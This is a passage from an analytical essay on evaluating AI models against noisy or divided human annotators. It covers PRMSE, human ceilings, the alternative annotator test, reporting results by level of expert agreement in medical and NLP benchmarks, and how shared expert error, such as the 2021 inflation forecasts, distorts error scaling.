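In *Using PRMSE to evaluate automated scoring systems*, Loukina, Madnani and colleagues (2020) simulated 10,000 responses with known true scores. They evaluated one system, which had an R² of 0.80 against the true scores, using pairs of raters whose scores correlated with each other at 0.40 to 0.80. The system's R² against the raters' average ranged from 0.43 to 0.71, depending only on which pair did the rating, while its PRMSE stayed between 0.76 and 0.82.

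They also tried a common form of the human yardstick, the agreement between two humans minus the agreement between human and machine. This difference ranged from −0.05 to −0.30 for the same system. When different raters scored different systems, it ranked some nearly perfect systems below mediocre ones. This is good evidence that comparing a system with human agreement doesn't make results from different datasets comparable.

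Loukina and colleagues recommend estimating PRMSE from at least 1,000 responses with two ratings each, or perhaps 500 if the raters agree well. With only 100 responses and low agreement, some estimates were around 1.6, although the true value can't exceed 1. PRMSE also assumes that the raters' errors average out to zero and don't depend on the essay. If all the raters overrate long essays, that bias becomes part of the "true" score, and a machine that copies it gets a better score.

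Removing noise can also make a model look much worse. *The Disagreement Deconvolution* (Gordon, Zhou and colleagues, 2021) examines systems such as comment filters, which make one decision for people who disagree. It compares that decision with each person's stable opinion, the answer they would give most often if asked repeatedly, rather than with the majority label or a soft label.

To estimate the stable opinions, they look at how often people contradict themselves. If an answer to a yes-or-no question departs from the person's stable opinion with probability p, two answers from that person will differ with probability r = 2p(1 − p). Solving for p gives

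p = (1 − √(1 − 2r)) / 2

In one group of contested comments, people changed their answer 29.1% of the time, so p is about 0.18. Subtracting p from each label's share, then dividing by 1 − 2p so that the shares again sum to one, turns a 60/40 split into roughly 65/35. Whatever a filter decides about that comment, at least 35% of people will disagree with it.

Gordon and colleagues applied this to a model that detects toxic comments. Its ROC AUC, the chance that it ranks a random toxic comment above a random harmless one, was 0.973 against the majority labels but only 0.726 against the stable opinions. The share of toxic labels it caught fell from 83% to 50%. The standard score therefore didn't reflect how many people would object to the model's decisions.

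However, a hypothetical model that always gave the majority label would have scored only 0.734, so the real model was close to the best score possible with a single decision per comment. On an image recognition task, where people mostly agree, such a hypothetical model still had an accuracy of 91.1%.

The correction avoids counting some of the noise in annotators' answers as model error. On a task about the credibility of articles, always giving the majority label matched 49.1% of the raw individual answers and 62.6% of the estimated stable ones. But the corrected figures depend on how the noise is estimated. A different way of estimating p raised the best possible score for toxic comments from 0.734 to 0.806.

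Gordon and colleagues tested the method on cases where the same person had labelled a comment at least three times, using that person's most frequent answer as a proxy for their stable opinion. The correction moved scores in the right direction but closed only 27% of the gap in accuracy and 36% of the gap in ROC AUC.

### Human ceilings

Papers often describe human agreement as a "ceiling", but the word can mean either a typical person's score or the best score any model could get. The two scores can differ greatly. *Interpretable, Fairly Evaluated Automated L2 Speaking Assessment that Beats the Single-Human Ceiling* (2026) used ratings of spoken fluency from 80 people. One trained rater's scores correlated at about 0.6 with the consensus, while a perfect model could reach about 0.99, because averaging 80 ratings removes nearly all the noise. A model that scores just above 0.6 therefore outperforms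 one rater but could still improve a great deal. *How Humans and LLMs Read Gender into "Gender-Neutral" Physical Descriptions* (2026) also distinguishes a typical rater from an ideal model.

A model can look superhuman if its distance from the average human rating is compared with the distance between two individual raters. In *SciFigQual-Bench* (2026), a benchmark on the quality of scientific figures, an AI agent came within one point of the average human rating 93.4% of the time, while pairs of human raters came within one point of each other only 71.5% of the time. The benchmark's documentation warns against comparing these numbers. Averaging reduces the effect of rater error on the model's figure but not on the human one. If each rater's error has variance v, the difference between two raters has variance 2v, but the difference between a perfect model and the mean of five raters has variance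 v/5.

For labels, researchers can derive a ceiling from the spread of answers. Suppose the aim is to predict the answer of one randomly chosen annotator. The lowest possible error on an item is 1 − max pₖ, where pₖ is the share of all potential annotators who would choose label k. If only the entropy H is known, Fano's inequality gives a looser limit on the error e for K possible labels:

H ≤ h(e) + e log₂(K − 1)

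Here h(e) is the entropy of a yes-or-no event with probability e. For a 60/40 split between two labels, both formulas give a minimum error of 40%.

Benchmarks rarely have enough annotators to measure how annotators split on an item. If three people label an item with a true 60/40 split, they all agree 28% of the time, and the item appears to have no unavoidable error. The rest of the time they split two to one, which suggests an unavoidable error of one third. The estimate averages 24%, but the true figure is 40%. With few annotators, evaluators therefore set the ceiling on accuracy too high and blame the model for errors that no model could avoid. Annotators' mistakes have the opposite effect, because they make items look more ambiguous than they are.

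Inoshita (2026), in *Bias-Corrected Ceilings of Emotion Predictability from Human Label Variation*, measured the combined effect on texts labelled by emotion, with an average of 3.4 annotators per text. With the emotions grouped into seven classes, a typical classifier had an error rate of 38.8%. Estimates of the unavoidable share of that error ranged from 38% to 103%, depending on the method. The lowest estimate leaves the classifier plenty of room to improve, while the highest is impossible because it means the classifier already beats the best possible predictor. The only claim that held up under all of Inoshita's checks was that at least about 33% of the error was unavoidable. A paper that reports a single human ceiling from three annotators per item claims far more precision than these results support.

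### Why a model can exceed human agreement

Even an exact ceiling based on human agreement applies only to predicting what people will say. Suppose each annotator answers a yes-or-no question correctly 80% of the time, and their errors are independent. Two annotators then agree 68% of the time, because both are right in 64% of cases and both are wrong in 4%. A model that is always right agrees with each of them 80% of the time. It agrees with people more than they agree with one another, so human agreement can't be the limit on its performance.

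Xu, Walder and Xu (2023), in *Humanly Certifying Superhuman Classifiers*, worked out what agreement does limit, which is the accuracy of the annotators:

average annotator's accuracy ≤ √(average agreement between annotators)

This upper bound on annotator accuracy holds if an annotator is at least as likely to be right when another annotator is right as when the other is wrong. In the example, the bound is √0.68, or about 82%, just above the true 80%. A model's true accuracy is also provably at least as high as its agreement with the majority label, under the further assumption that when the majority is wrong, the model is at least as likely to give the right answer as any particular wrong one.

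Together, these results can show that a model is more accurate than the average annotator without anyone knowing the true answers. On a dataset about whether one sentence follows from another, the annotators' average accuracy was at most about 88%, or 90% by a more cautious calculation. One model agreed with the combined human labels 91.9% of the time, and Xu and colleagues calculated a confidence above 99.9% that it beat the average annotator. On a task with five grades of sentiment, the best model they considered reached 59%. This was below the 66% upper limit on the annotators' average accuracy, so they could not show that the model beat the average annotator.

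The confidence figure covers only sampling error, so it doesn't account for the weakest assumption, the one about the majority's mistakes. That assumption held when Xu and colleagues checked it on images in which people had to find the most common color or shape. But they had trained the models on generated images with known answers, so the training data contained no human mistakes for the models to learn. Models for language tasks usually learn from human labels, including the mistakes people share. They may repeat those mistakes, in which case high agreement with the majority would overstate their accuracy. Xu and colleagues recommend checking the assumptions against a small set of true answers where possible.

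### How a noisy panel makes the test easier

The main weakness of the human yardstick is that worse annotators make a model look better. Suppose three annotators answer yes-or-no questions and each is right with probability a, while the model is right with probability m, and all errors are independent. When the two remaining annotators disagree, the model and the left-out annotator always tie, so only the items on which those two agree can separate them. The gap between ρ_h and ρ_f in the alternative annotator test is then

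(a − m)(2a − 1)

The gap shrinks both because the annotators are less accurate and because fewer items can separate them from the model. The table also gives Cohen's kappa, which measures agreement beyond chance, with 0 for chance and 1 for perfect agreement. The kappa values assume that both answers are equally common.

| Annotators' accuracy | Kappa | Gap for a model that is right 70% of the time | Gap for a coin flip |
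|---|---|---|---|
| 95% | 0.81 | 0.225 | 0.405 |
| 85% | 0.49 | 0.105 | 0.245 |
| 75% | 0.25 | 0.025 | 0.125 |
| 65% | 0.09 | −0.015 | 0.045 |

With an allowance ε of 0.2 and enough items, the 70% model fails only against the best annotators. A coin flip passes against annotators who are right 75% of the time. In this setting, the gap for a coin flip is half of kappa, so a coin flip passes whenever kappa is below 2ε.

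Calderon and colleagues warn that researchers could deliberately choose weak annotators. They ask researchers to report human agreement and, when it is low, to use an allowance of 0.1 or less. In the table, that stops the coin flip from passing unless kappa is below 0.2. They also note that disagreement makes each comparison noisier, so a good model can fail against a poor panel if there are too few items. Low agreement therefore makes both a pass and a fail less trustworthy.

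A newer version of the test, *AltRA-Test* (Omar, Dror and colleagues, 2026), scales the allowance directly by human disagreement. It replaces one of three human labels on each item with the model's and measures how much agreement falls. The permitted fall is 0.1 × (1 − R), where R is the humans' agreement beyond chance, so it is 0.01 when R is 0.9 and 0.08 when R is 0.2.

The study covered 18 models and 20 datasets. Models passed the test in 35% of the 201 pairings of model and dataset with the default prompt, and in 47% when each model used its best prompt. One image dataset had independent correct labels, so the test's verdicts could be checked. Eight of the nine combinations of model and prompt that were at least as accurate as the average annotator passed, and none of the 36 less accurate ones did. That is encouraging, but human agreement on those images was 0.88, so the check doesn't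 show how the test behaves when annotators are divided.

When agreement is very low, random answers can pass this test too. A random label agrees with the two remaining people only by chance, so just one of the three pairs still agrees beyond chance and R falls by about two thirds. This drop is less than 0.1 × (1 − R) when R is below about 0.13. In simulations with a limited number of items, Omar and colleagues found that random answers began to pass when R was below 0.1. They recommend using the test only when R is at least 0.2.

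That threshold excludes random answers, but passing against a divided panel is still not equivalent to passing against a reliable one. The model may have matched people mainly on items that nobody could answer consistently, and it could still do worse than them on items where experts agree.

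## The case for leaving errors unscaled and reporting them by level of agreement

An evaluator can check whether a model fails where experts agree by reporting those items separately. In a stratified evaluation, the evaluator sorts the items into bands by how much the experts agreed and gives the raw error for each band. Here are the results for models A and B, with items 1 and 3 as the high-agreement band:

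| | Mean raw error of A | Mean raw error of B |
|---|---|---|
| High agreement (items 1 and 3) | 5.0 | 2.0 |
| Low agreement (item 2) | 5.0 | 30.0 |

A is equally accurate in both bands, while B is better than A on the settled items and much worse on the contested one. A has the lower mean raw error and B has the lower mean scaled error, but neither mean shows this pattern.

People can also use the bands to predict how each model would do on their own cases. If a share c of a clinic's cases resemble item 2, the clinic can expect an average error of 5 from A and 2(1 − c) + 30c from B. These are equal when c is 3/28, or about 11%. A clinic that cares only about average error should choose B if its share of contested cases is lower than that, and A if it is higher.

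### Harm does not shrink when experts disagree

Suppose the three quantities in the example are drug doses. A patient who receives B's dose on item 2 gets 30 units too much, and the drug has the same effect whether or not experts disagreed about the dose. Dividing by the experts' standard deviation turns this error into 1.5, less than A's 2.0 for missing item 1 by four units.

Chen, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Right Diagnosis, Unsafe Route*, replayed hospital stays and had AI systems decide what to do at each step using only the evidence available at that point. They rated every decision separately for clinical validity and potential harm, because an unjustified test may be unacceptable but nearly harmless, while a defensible treatment may still carry a moderate risk. In the cardiology cases from one teaching hospital, 55.2% of the runs that reached an acceptable final diagnosis included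 a decision with moderate or severe potential harm.

An AI judge and the clinicians also differed most about potential harm. If clinicians differ most from one another about harm too, dividing errors by that disagreement would shrink the harm errors most, a serious mistake in a safety audit. The researchers instead passed decisions with high disagreement to senior physicians.

*First, do NOHARM* (Wu, Nateghi Haredasht and colleagues, 2025) weights errors by their consequences. Specialists rated 4,249 possible actions in cases drawn from real consultations. Individual models made potentially severe errors in 2.9% to 24.6% of cases, compared with 37% for doing nothing. Most severe errors were omissions, which a reader of the model's advice could easily miss.

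Disagreement among experts can be a good reason to doubt that a model made an error, but it doesn't make a real error less harmful. Suppose an evaluator counts a severe error as three times as bad as a moderate one, and thinks there is a 40% chance that a recommendation is severely harmful and that it is otherwise harmless. Its expected harm is 0.4 × 3 = 1.2 times that of an error that is certainly moderate.

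The best reply to the argument from harm is that doctors would have made errors on the contested cases too, so using the model may add little harm. That matters to a hospital deciding whether to use the model, but the hospital can account for it without scaling if evaluators report the human error next to the model's error, in the same units. In the example, the two experts answered 20 and 60 on item 2, where the truth was 60, so their average error was 20. B's error of 30 is therefore 10 points worse than the experts' average, and A's error of 5 is 15 points better.

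The argument is much weaker when the disagreement is about taste, such as whether a chatbot should recommend a gold necklace or a silver one, because neither recommendation hurts anyone.

### The coin-toss model

The other argument for stratified evaluation is that a single score mixes items that can distinguish good systems from bad ones with items that can't. Elangovan and colleagues explain this by modeling an expert's answer as the toss of a weighted coin.

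Suppose the reference for each item is the majority label, and a share p of all experts would choose it. A new expert from the same population then matches the reference with probability p. If the items are independent, the expert's expected accuracy over N items with the same agreement rate is

expected accuracy = p, with a standard error of √(p(1 − p)/N)

A random guesser is right half the time on a two-way question, whatever p is. The expert's expected lead over the guesser is therefore p − 0.5. It is 40 percentage points when nine in ten experts agree, 10 points when six in ten agree, and zero when they split evenly. With four possible answers, a guesser is right a quarter of the time, so the expert's expected lead is zero when p is 0.25.

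The lead also takes longer to detect when agreement is low. If the expert and the guesser answer independently, the expert's expected lead reaches two standard errors after about 9 items when p is 0.9, but only after about 196 items when p is 0.6. High scores are also very unlikely on contested items. Here is the chance of getting at least 80% right on two-way questions:

| | 10 items | 100 items |
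|---|---|---|
| Random guesser | 5% | almost zero |
| Expert, p = 0.6 | 17% | 0.002% |
| Expert, p = 0.9 | 93% | over 99% |

Elangovan and colleagues advise against judging a model on a two-way task by its overall score alone when that score is below 80%. Suppose experts agree completely on half of a benchmark's items and have an agreement rate of 0.6 on the other half. A typical expert scores 100% on the first half and 60% on the second, for an average of 80%. A model that scores 90% and 70% has the same average, although it gets one in ten of the items with complete agreement wrong.

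That model does better than the expert on the contested items, which is possible because a model can learn what most experts say. When p is 0.6, a classifier that answers like a randomly chosen expert has an expected accuracy of 60%, but one that always predicts the majority label would score 100%. Elangovan and colleagues overgeneralize when they conclude that the expected accuracy is 60% for any classifier.

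For the F1 score, the share of positive cases matters too. F1 is the harmonic mean of precision, the share of reported cases that are real, and recall, the share of real cases found. Let m be the share of items with a positive majority label, and suppose an expert matches the majority with probability p on positive and negative items alike. The expert can expect mpN true positives and (1 − p)N mistakes of either kind, so

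expected F1 = 2mp / (2mp + 1 − p)

Suppose 10 of 1,000 scans show a rare disease, and p, the probability that an expert classifies a scan correctly, is 0.9. The expert finds 9 of the 10 cases and raises 99 false alarms among the 990 healthy patients. Precision is 9/108, or 8%, and F1 is only 0.15, although the expert is right on 90% of the scans. If half the scans showed the disease, the same expert would have an F1 of 0.90. An evaluator who reports F1 by level of agreement therefore also needs to report the share of positive cases at each level.

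### What stratification found in chest X-rays

Elangovan and colleagues tested these predictions on the CheXpert X-rays described earlier, whose reference labels came from five radiologists. They compared three other radiologists with four general-purpose models: Gemini 2.5 Pro, Gemini 3, Gemini 3.1 and GPT-5.1. These models are no longer the strongest, so the results are better evidence about the evaluation method than about what AI can now do.

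The three radiologists averaged 63% accuracy on findings where the reference panel split three to two, and 95% where it was unanimous. The coin-toss model predicts 60% and nearly 100%, so it describes real experts fairly well.

The clearest difference between people and models was on support devices, such as tubes and pacemakers:

| Agreement rate | X-rays | Radiologists' F1 | Gemini 3's F1 | Radiologists' accuracy | Gemini 3's accuracy |
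|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6 | 50 | 0.72 | 0.75 | 67% | 62% |
| 0.8 | 105 | 0.93 | 0.86 | 90% | 77% |
| 1.0 | 345 | 0.98 | 0.76 | 98% | 72% |
| All | 500 | 0.93 | 0.78 | 93% | 72% |

When the panel was unanimous, the radiologists' F1 was 22 points higher than Gemini 3's, and GPT-5.1 did no better than Gemini 3. Gemini 3 was missing devices, or reporting ones that weren't there, on X-rays that all five radiologists agreed on. The overall gap of 15 points understates this failure.

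On the most contested X-rays, the four models averaged an F1 of about 0.76 and seemed to beat the radiologists. But the radiologists' accuracy was 5 points higher than Gemini 3's. With only 50 X-rays, the standard error of an accuracy near 65% is about 7 points, so neither result is strong evidence.

The results for cardiomegaly, an enlarged heart, look even more dramatic, but much of the difference comes from how rare the finding was where the panel was unanimous. Gemini 3 was only 0.02 behind the radiologists on F1 overall, but 0.35 behind on the unanimous X-rays. Only 6 of those 162 X-rays were positive, compared with about half in the most contested band. The published figures imply that Gemini 3 found about four of the six and raised about 13 false alarms, which F1 penalises heavily when positive cases are rare. In accuracy, the radiologists' lead grew only from 3 points in the most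 contested band to 7 in the unanimous one. The false alarms are still worth knowing about, but the F1 gap makes the failure look larger than it was.

Contested items can also put models in the wrong order. Gemini 2.5 appeared better than Gemini 3 on the X-rays with the lowest agreement, but Gemini 3 was ahead on the unanimous ones.

But contested items can be useful if there are enough of them. Elangovan and colleagues also tested four language models on three large datasets, where the task is to judge whether one sentence follows from another. The best and worst models were 20–22 points apart on unanimous items and 10–11 points apart on items with an agreement rate of 0.6. Apart from one tie, the four models ranked in the same order at both levels of agreement on all three datasets. Each dataset had about 1,500 contested items, compared with 50 for support devices, so sample size probably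 explains much of the difference in reliability.

### AI judges and the reference panel's perfect score

Elangovan, Xu and colleagues (2024), in *Beyond Correlation*, had already applied stratification to AI judges. They measured agreement with Krippendorff's alpha, which is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for the agreement expected by chance. Here are the results for Claude 3 Sonnet on one of the sentence datasets, where five people had labelled each item:

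| Human agreement rate | Share of items | Agreement among people | Agreement between Sonnet and the human majority |
|---|---|---|---|
| All items | 100% | 0.70 | 0.72 |
| 1.0 | 58% | 1.00 | 0.83 |
| 0.8 | 25% | 0.39 | 0.66 |
| Below 0.8 | 16% | 0.04 | 0.37 |

Across all items, Sonnet seemed to agree with people about as well as they agreed with one another. When the items were separated by level of human agreement, Sonnet did worse than people where people agreed and better where they didn't. The researchers conclude that the apparent match with human performance comes largely from noisy labels. In their simulation, even a random labeller seems to do well when many items are contested, because if two people disagree on a two-way question, a random third answer must match one of them.

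The comparison is biased against models, though. People score 1.00 in the unanimous band because the evaluator selected the items on which they agreed. Suppose each of five annotators independently gets 10% of easy two-way questions wrong. All five are right on 59% of the questions. On those questions, a sixth annotator or a model of the same ability would score 90% and look 10 points worse than the five.

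The contested bands have the opposite problem, since selecting items on which people disagreed guarantees low human agreement. The human figure also compares individuals with one another, while Sonnet's compares the majority of its 20 sampled answers with the human majority, and taking a majority removes noise. We would therefore expect a pattern close to the one in the table even if Sonnet were as good as a typical annotator. The table shows that Sonnet disagrees with the human consensus on some settled items, but it doesn't show that another person would disagree with it less.

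The X-ray study avoids this flaw because the three test radiologists didn't help form the bands. They sometimes disagreed with a unanimous panel, and their average F1 on cardiomegaly in the unanimous band was 0.70. If the researchers had scored members of the reference panel instead, the human F1 would have been 1.00 and Gemini 3's deficit would have grown from 0.35 to 0.65 without any change in its answers.

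In the same study's reanalysis of about 200,000 mammograms, no separate doctor had read the scans, so the researchers simulated one by picking at random from the labels that formed the reference. The simulated doctor was 25 percentage points more accurate than the AI system on disputed scans and 42 points more accurate on undisputed ones. Some of that increase comes from the simulation, which guaranteed the doctor a perfect score on undisputed scans because every label matched the reference.

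On items that a benchmark's annotators agreed on, each annotator scores 100 by construction. This flaw is common and easy to overlook. *E-Waste-Bench* (2026), a benchmark for sorting images of data-centre hardware, handles it well by disclosing it for its 782 agreed images. Qwen3.5 scores 80.4% on those images and Gemma 3 scores 73.3%. These scores are useful for comparing the two models, but their distance from 100 doesn't measure how far the models are behind a person.

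*Evaluating Language Models in Realistic Conversational Contexts* (2026) found that an AI judge's performance closely followed the level of agreement among five annotators, and concluded that human disagreement is a valid measure of difficulty. That conclusion is too strong, because when only two of the five chose the winning label, a different panel could easily have chosen another, and even an excellent judge would match it less often. The choice of scale also made a large difference, even when the annotators were unanimous. On those items, roughly 25% of the total, the judge scored 0.93 with a two-way scale but only 0.63 with a graded one.

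An evaluator with only one panel can fix most of this by leaving out one expert at a time, as the alternative annotator test does. The remaining experts determine each item's agreement band and majority label, and the evaluator scores the model and the left-out expert against that label. Sorting each item with one fewer vote is a real loss with three annotators but a minor one with ten.

### Forecasts by difficulty and by disagreement between systems

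Forecasting researchers can sort questions in a similar way without human experts. *Evolving with Open Worlds* (Chen, Liang and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that learns from its own forecasts. The researchers sort their evaluation questions by difficulty and disagreement. They measure difficulty by the entropy of the average forecast, which is higher when that forecast is more uncertain, and disagreement by the variance of the systems' probabilities. For each measure, they divide the questions into three equal groups using only the forecasts, not the outcomes.

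Scaling errors by difficulty can give very different results from scaling them by disagreement. If one system gives an event a 90% chance and another gives it 10%, the average is 50%, and both difficulty and disagreement are high. If both systems answer 50%, difficulty is just as high but disagreement is zero. Dividing errors by disagreement would treat these two cases very differently, although the average forecast is equally uncertain in both.

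Within each group, the researchers calculate an absolute loss and a question-adjusted loss. On multiple-choice questions, the absolute loss is the mean Brier score, and the adjusted loss subtracts all the systems' average score on the same question to account for difficulty. For numerical questions, they divide each system's error by the geometric mean of all the systems' errors and take the natural logarithm, so an error half that mean scores −0.69.

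Reporting both losses helps because the adjusted loss, like other difficulty adjustments, hides mistakes that every system makes. If every system gives an event a 95% chance and it doesn't happen, the question goes into the easy, low-disagreement group, but its absolute loss is very large. A high absolute loss on supposedly easy questions is therefore a sign that the systems share a blind spot.

This method still depends on which systems take part. Adding several weak or unusual forecasters can move questions between groups even if the questions haven't changed. Such groups are useful for comparing systems in one evaluation, but much less useful for tracking progress over several years.

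### The costs of reporting by level of agreement

The most obvious problem is that a band can contain too few cases to measure performance. In the X-ray study, the panel was unanimous on 394 X-rays for pneumonia, but only about two of them were positive. The radiologists' average F1 on these X-rays was 0.34, with a standard deviation of 0.29, which is almost no evidence of how well they detect pneumonia. A benchmark of 500 items can be large enough for an overall score but much too small to score each of three bands separately.

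A small panel can also largely agree on a contested item by chance, so evaluators put some items in the wrong band. If experts in general would split 60/40 on an item, a panel of five will split four to one 34% of the time and agree unanimously 9% of the time. More annotators would help, but they are expensive. Elangovan and colleagues suggest collecting several labels per item mainly when even experts score poorly. They also suggest reporting the number of labels and the size of each band.

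The boundaries between bands are partly arbitrary. Five annotators on a two-way question can produce only three agreement rates, but with larger panels an evaluator has to decide whether a rate of 0.8 is high or middling. Fixing the boundary in advance prevents the evaluator from choosing the one that makes a favoured model look best. It also helps to sort the items in a different way. *Beyond Correlation* grouped them by the number of different labels people gave, and the main pattern remained.

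More bands also mean more chances to find a difference by luck. Four models, nine findings and three bands give 108 comparisons with radiologists. If there were no real differences, about five would still be significant at the usual 5% level. Reporting only the most striking one can mislead readers as badly as reporting any single score.

Stratified results don't give a single ranking either. B does better in one band and A does better in the other, so anyone choosing between them must decide how much each band matters. This is inconvenient for a public leaderboard, but a single score also depends on a choice of weights. A raw average weights each band by how many of its items the benchmark happens to include, and dividing by disagreement gives contested items less weight. Chen, Liang and colleagues keep a single overall rating and use the groups to diagnose where systems differ, which is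 probably the best compromise for most benchmarks.

The hardest problem is that the two arguments for stratification have conflicting implications for contested cases. Under the argument from harm, errors on these cases should count in full, but under the coin-toss model, the majority label is a poor way to detect those errors. An evaluator who responds by looking only at the unanimous band gives contested cases even less weight than one who divides errors by disagreement.

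That would be bad in medicine, because doctors often seek advice about the cases they find hard to settle. Wu and colleagues built their benchmark from messages in which doctors asked specialists for help. When experts disagree on cases like these, it is better to improve the reference answer, for example with a biopsy or the patient's later progress. If experts split three to two on whether a shadow is cancer and a biopsy then finds cancer, the evaluator can count a model's miss in full.

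## Whether disagreement shows how large an error should be

A biopsy can also show that a unanimous panel was wrong. This is a serious problem for evaluators who divide errors by expert disagreement, because they assume that the spread of the experts' answers shows how far off a competent answer is likely to be. The other positions depend much less on this assumption. Evaluators who subtract difficulty measure the experts' errors directly, and those who report raw errors by level of agreement don't have to decide how large an error should be.

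### Shared and individual error

An expert's error has a part that all the experts share, perhaps because they learned from the same textbook or lack the same fact, and a part that is the expert's own. If s is the shared error on an item and dⱼ is the individual error of expert j, then

answer of expert j = truth + s + dⱼ

Suppose the individual errors are independent, with mean zero and standard deviation σ. The shared error s differs from item to item, and the shared variance τ² is the average of s² over many items.

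The experts' standard deviation depends only on how far each answer is from the experts' mean. The truth and s are the same for every expert, so subtracting the mean removes both. The standard deviation therefore estimates σ and does not depend on s. If every expert's answer were 50 points higher, the standard deviation would be the same.

The mean of n experts is off by s plus the average of their individual errors, so its expected squared error is

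τ² + σ²/n

Here is how this works out if τ is 6 and σ is 10:

| Number of experts | Squared error from the shared part | Squared error from the individual part | Typical error of the mean |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 36 | 100 | 11.7 |
| 4 | 36 | 25 | 7.8 |
| 25 | 36 | 4 | 6.3 |
| 100 | 36 | 1 | 6.1 |

The mean of 100 experts is typically off by about 6 points, compared with the error of about 1 point you would expect from the spread alone.

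A single expert's typical error is √(τ² + σ²), where τ is the typical size of the error all the experts share and σ is the spread of their individual errors. The spread is a fair scale if τ is always small compared with σ, because the typical error is then close to σ. It is also fair if τ grows in proportion to σ. For example, if τ is always three quarters of σ, the typical error is always 1.25σ. Dividing by σ then makes every scaled error 25% too large, which doesn't affect any ranking.

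The spread among experts is a bad scale when their shared error varies for unrelated reasons. Suppose the spread σ is 2 points on two topics, but the shared error τ is 0 on the first and 20 on the second. Experts typically miss by 2 points on the first topic and 20 on the second. Dividing by σ gives a model that misses by 10 points a scaled error of 5 on both, although its error is five times an expert's on the first topic and half an expert's on the second.

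On questions of taste, an evaluator can define the reference as the average opinion of a population. If the annotators are a fair sample of that population, their shared error is zero by definition. This helps explain why the positions differ. Researchers who study offensive comments can reasonably treat the spread as a complete measure of how far people are from the reference, but researchers who study forecasts or diagnoses can't.

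### Scoring models against a mistaken consensus

On item 3 of the example, the two experts answered 28 and 32, and the truth was 50. Their mean missed by 20 points, ten times the standard deviation of their answers. If their errors were independent, the gap between their answers would imply a squared error of about 4 for the mean. The actual squared error was 400, so the experts appear to have shared almost all of it.

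If nobody had ever learned the true values, the evaluator would have measured the models' errors from the expert mean instead. Here are the scaled errors with each reference:

| | A, from the truth | B, from the truth | A, from the expert mean | B, from the expert mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Item 1 | 2.00 | 0.50 | 2.50 | 1.00 |
| Item 2 | 0.25 | 1.50 | 1.25 | 2.50 |
| Item 3 | 3.00 | 1.50 | 7.00 | 8.50 |
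| Mean | 1.75 | 1.17 | 3.58 | 4.00 |

On item 3, B is 8.5 standard deviations from the consensus and A is 7, although B is closer to the truth. This item also decides the overall result, because without it B would lead by 1.75 to 1.88 even when scored against the expert mean.

Dividing errors by expert disagreement makes this problem worse. It raises item 3's share of the total distance from the expert mean from 32% to 65% for A and from 25% to 71% for B. The method gives the most weight to items on which experts agree, so a mistake that all the experts make distorts the ranking most.

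### The inflation forecasts of 2021

Policymakers at the US central bank made an error of this kind in mid-2021, when they projected inflation for 2022. In the Federal Reserve's *Summary of Economic Projections* (2021), their individual projections ranged from 1.6% to 2.5%, with a median of 2.1%. The central tendency, which leaves out the three highest and three lowest projections, was only 1.9% to 2.3%.

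Inflation in 2022 was 6.0% (Federal Reserve, 2025). The policymakers' median projection missed by 3.9 percentage points, more than four times the range of their projections. With about 18 participants and a range of 0.9 points, the standard deviation was probably about 0.25 points, so the miss was about 16 standard deviations. A model that forecast 4% would have had a scaled error of about 8, which looks terrible, even though its raw error would have been about half that of the policymakers.

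These projections aren't pure forecasts, because each policymaker assumes that the bank will follow the policy they consider appropriate. But private forecasters made the same mistake. The Chicago Fed's *Forecasting Inflation During the Pandemic* (2025) compares the policymakers with two groups of private forecasters on core inflation, which leaves out food and energy. Here are the average errors of their median forecasts for the following year, in percentage points:

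| | Forecasts made from late 2011 to 2019 | Forecasts made from mid-2020 to 2023 |
|---|---|---|
| Policymakers | 0.28 | 1.39 |
| Primary dealers (banks that trade directly with the central bank) | 0.36 | 1.46 |
| Professional forecasters | 0.34 | 1.54 |

The three groups' forecasts moved closely together throughout. The Chicago Fed finds this unsurprising for policymakers and professional forecasters, since they use similar macroeconomic frameworks and follow the same news. Asking more professional forecasters would therefore have made little difference. Households were more accurate in this period, although they had been clearly less accurate before the pandemic. They usually expect higher inflation than professionals do, but they were still more accurate after the researchers adjusted for that.

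Asking forecasters how uncertain they were would not have solved the problem either. The economist Jason Furman (2022) cites a survey from May 2021 in which 36 private forecasters had a median forecast of 2.3% for that year's core inflation. As a group, they gave a 0.5% chance that it would exceed 4%, and it turned out to be about 4.5%.

In *Disagreement about U.S. and Euro-Area Inflation Forecasts*, Glick and Kouchekinia (2021) reported that forecasters' views of inflation had moved further apart since the pandemic began. The wider spread gave some warning that forecasting had become harder, but it rose far too little to show how large the errors would be.

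Some of the experts' shared error was probably unavoidable, but the spread of their forecasts doesn't measure either that part or the rest. The Chicago Fed researchers point out that a well-founded forecast can fail because of an event such as the invasion of Ukraine. An AI system could not have foreseen the invasion any better, so an evaluator has good reason to allow for the resulting error. But a better system might avoid a mistake that comes from a shared economic model, and excusing that mistake would hide the kind of improvement people hope for.

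An evaluation could scale errors by the size of past errors instead of by the spread. The central bank publishes a range based on its past errors alongside its projections, such as ±1.9 percentage points for growth in 2022. Past errors are a better scale in principle because they include the error that forecasters share. They would still have been far too small a scale for inflation in 2021, because the average error was about to grow fivefold.

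### Disagreement and uncertainty in economic surveys

A single episode can't establish how often disagreement misleads. Economists have studied this more systematically using surveys that collect both a single-number forecast and a probability distribution from each forecaster. The spread of the single numbers measures disagreement, and the width of each distribution measures how uncertain that forecaster feels, so researchers can check whether disagreement and uncertainty rise and fall together.

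*The Behavior of Uncertainty and Disagreement and Their Roles in Economic Prediction* (Rich and Tracy, 2017) describes the American evidence as mixed. Zarnowitz and Lambros (1987) found a modest positive link between disagreement and uncertainty. Giordani and Söderlind (2003) found a stronger one, but critics question how they estimated uncertainty. Lahiri and Sheng (2010) found a meaningful link only when volatility was low. The shared-error model predicts this pattern if volatile periods are when large shocks upset everyone's forecasts at once.

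Some of these results may also depend on how the survey questions are designed. Forecasters assign probabilities to fixed intervals, such as inflation between 2% and 3%, whose widths have changed over the years. Knüppel and Pavlova (2026), in *Survey design and professional forecasters*, warn that several of the American findings, including Lahiri and Sheng's, depend on these widths.

Rich and Tracy studied a European survey in which about 50 forecasters per quarter predict inflation, growth and unemployment. They found little connection between disagreement and uncertainty in one-year-ahead forecasts. The uncertainty forecasters felt varied largely from person to person, while their disagreement varied largely with the date. In a 2018 follow-up, they found no economically meaningful link in either calm or volatile periods.

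This evidence is limited because a forecaster's stated uncertainty is a poor predictor of how wrong the forecast will be. Rich and Tracy cite studies of both the European and American surveys that found little connection between the two. Disagreement could therefore track forecasters' errors even if it doesn't track their stated uncertainty.

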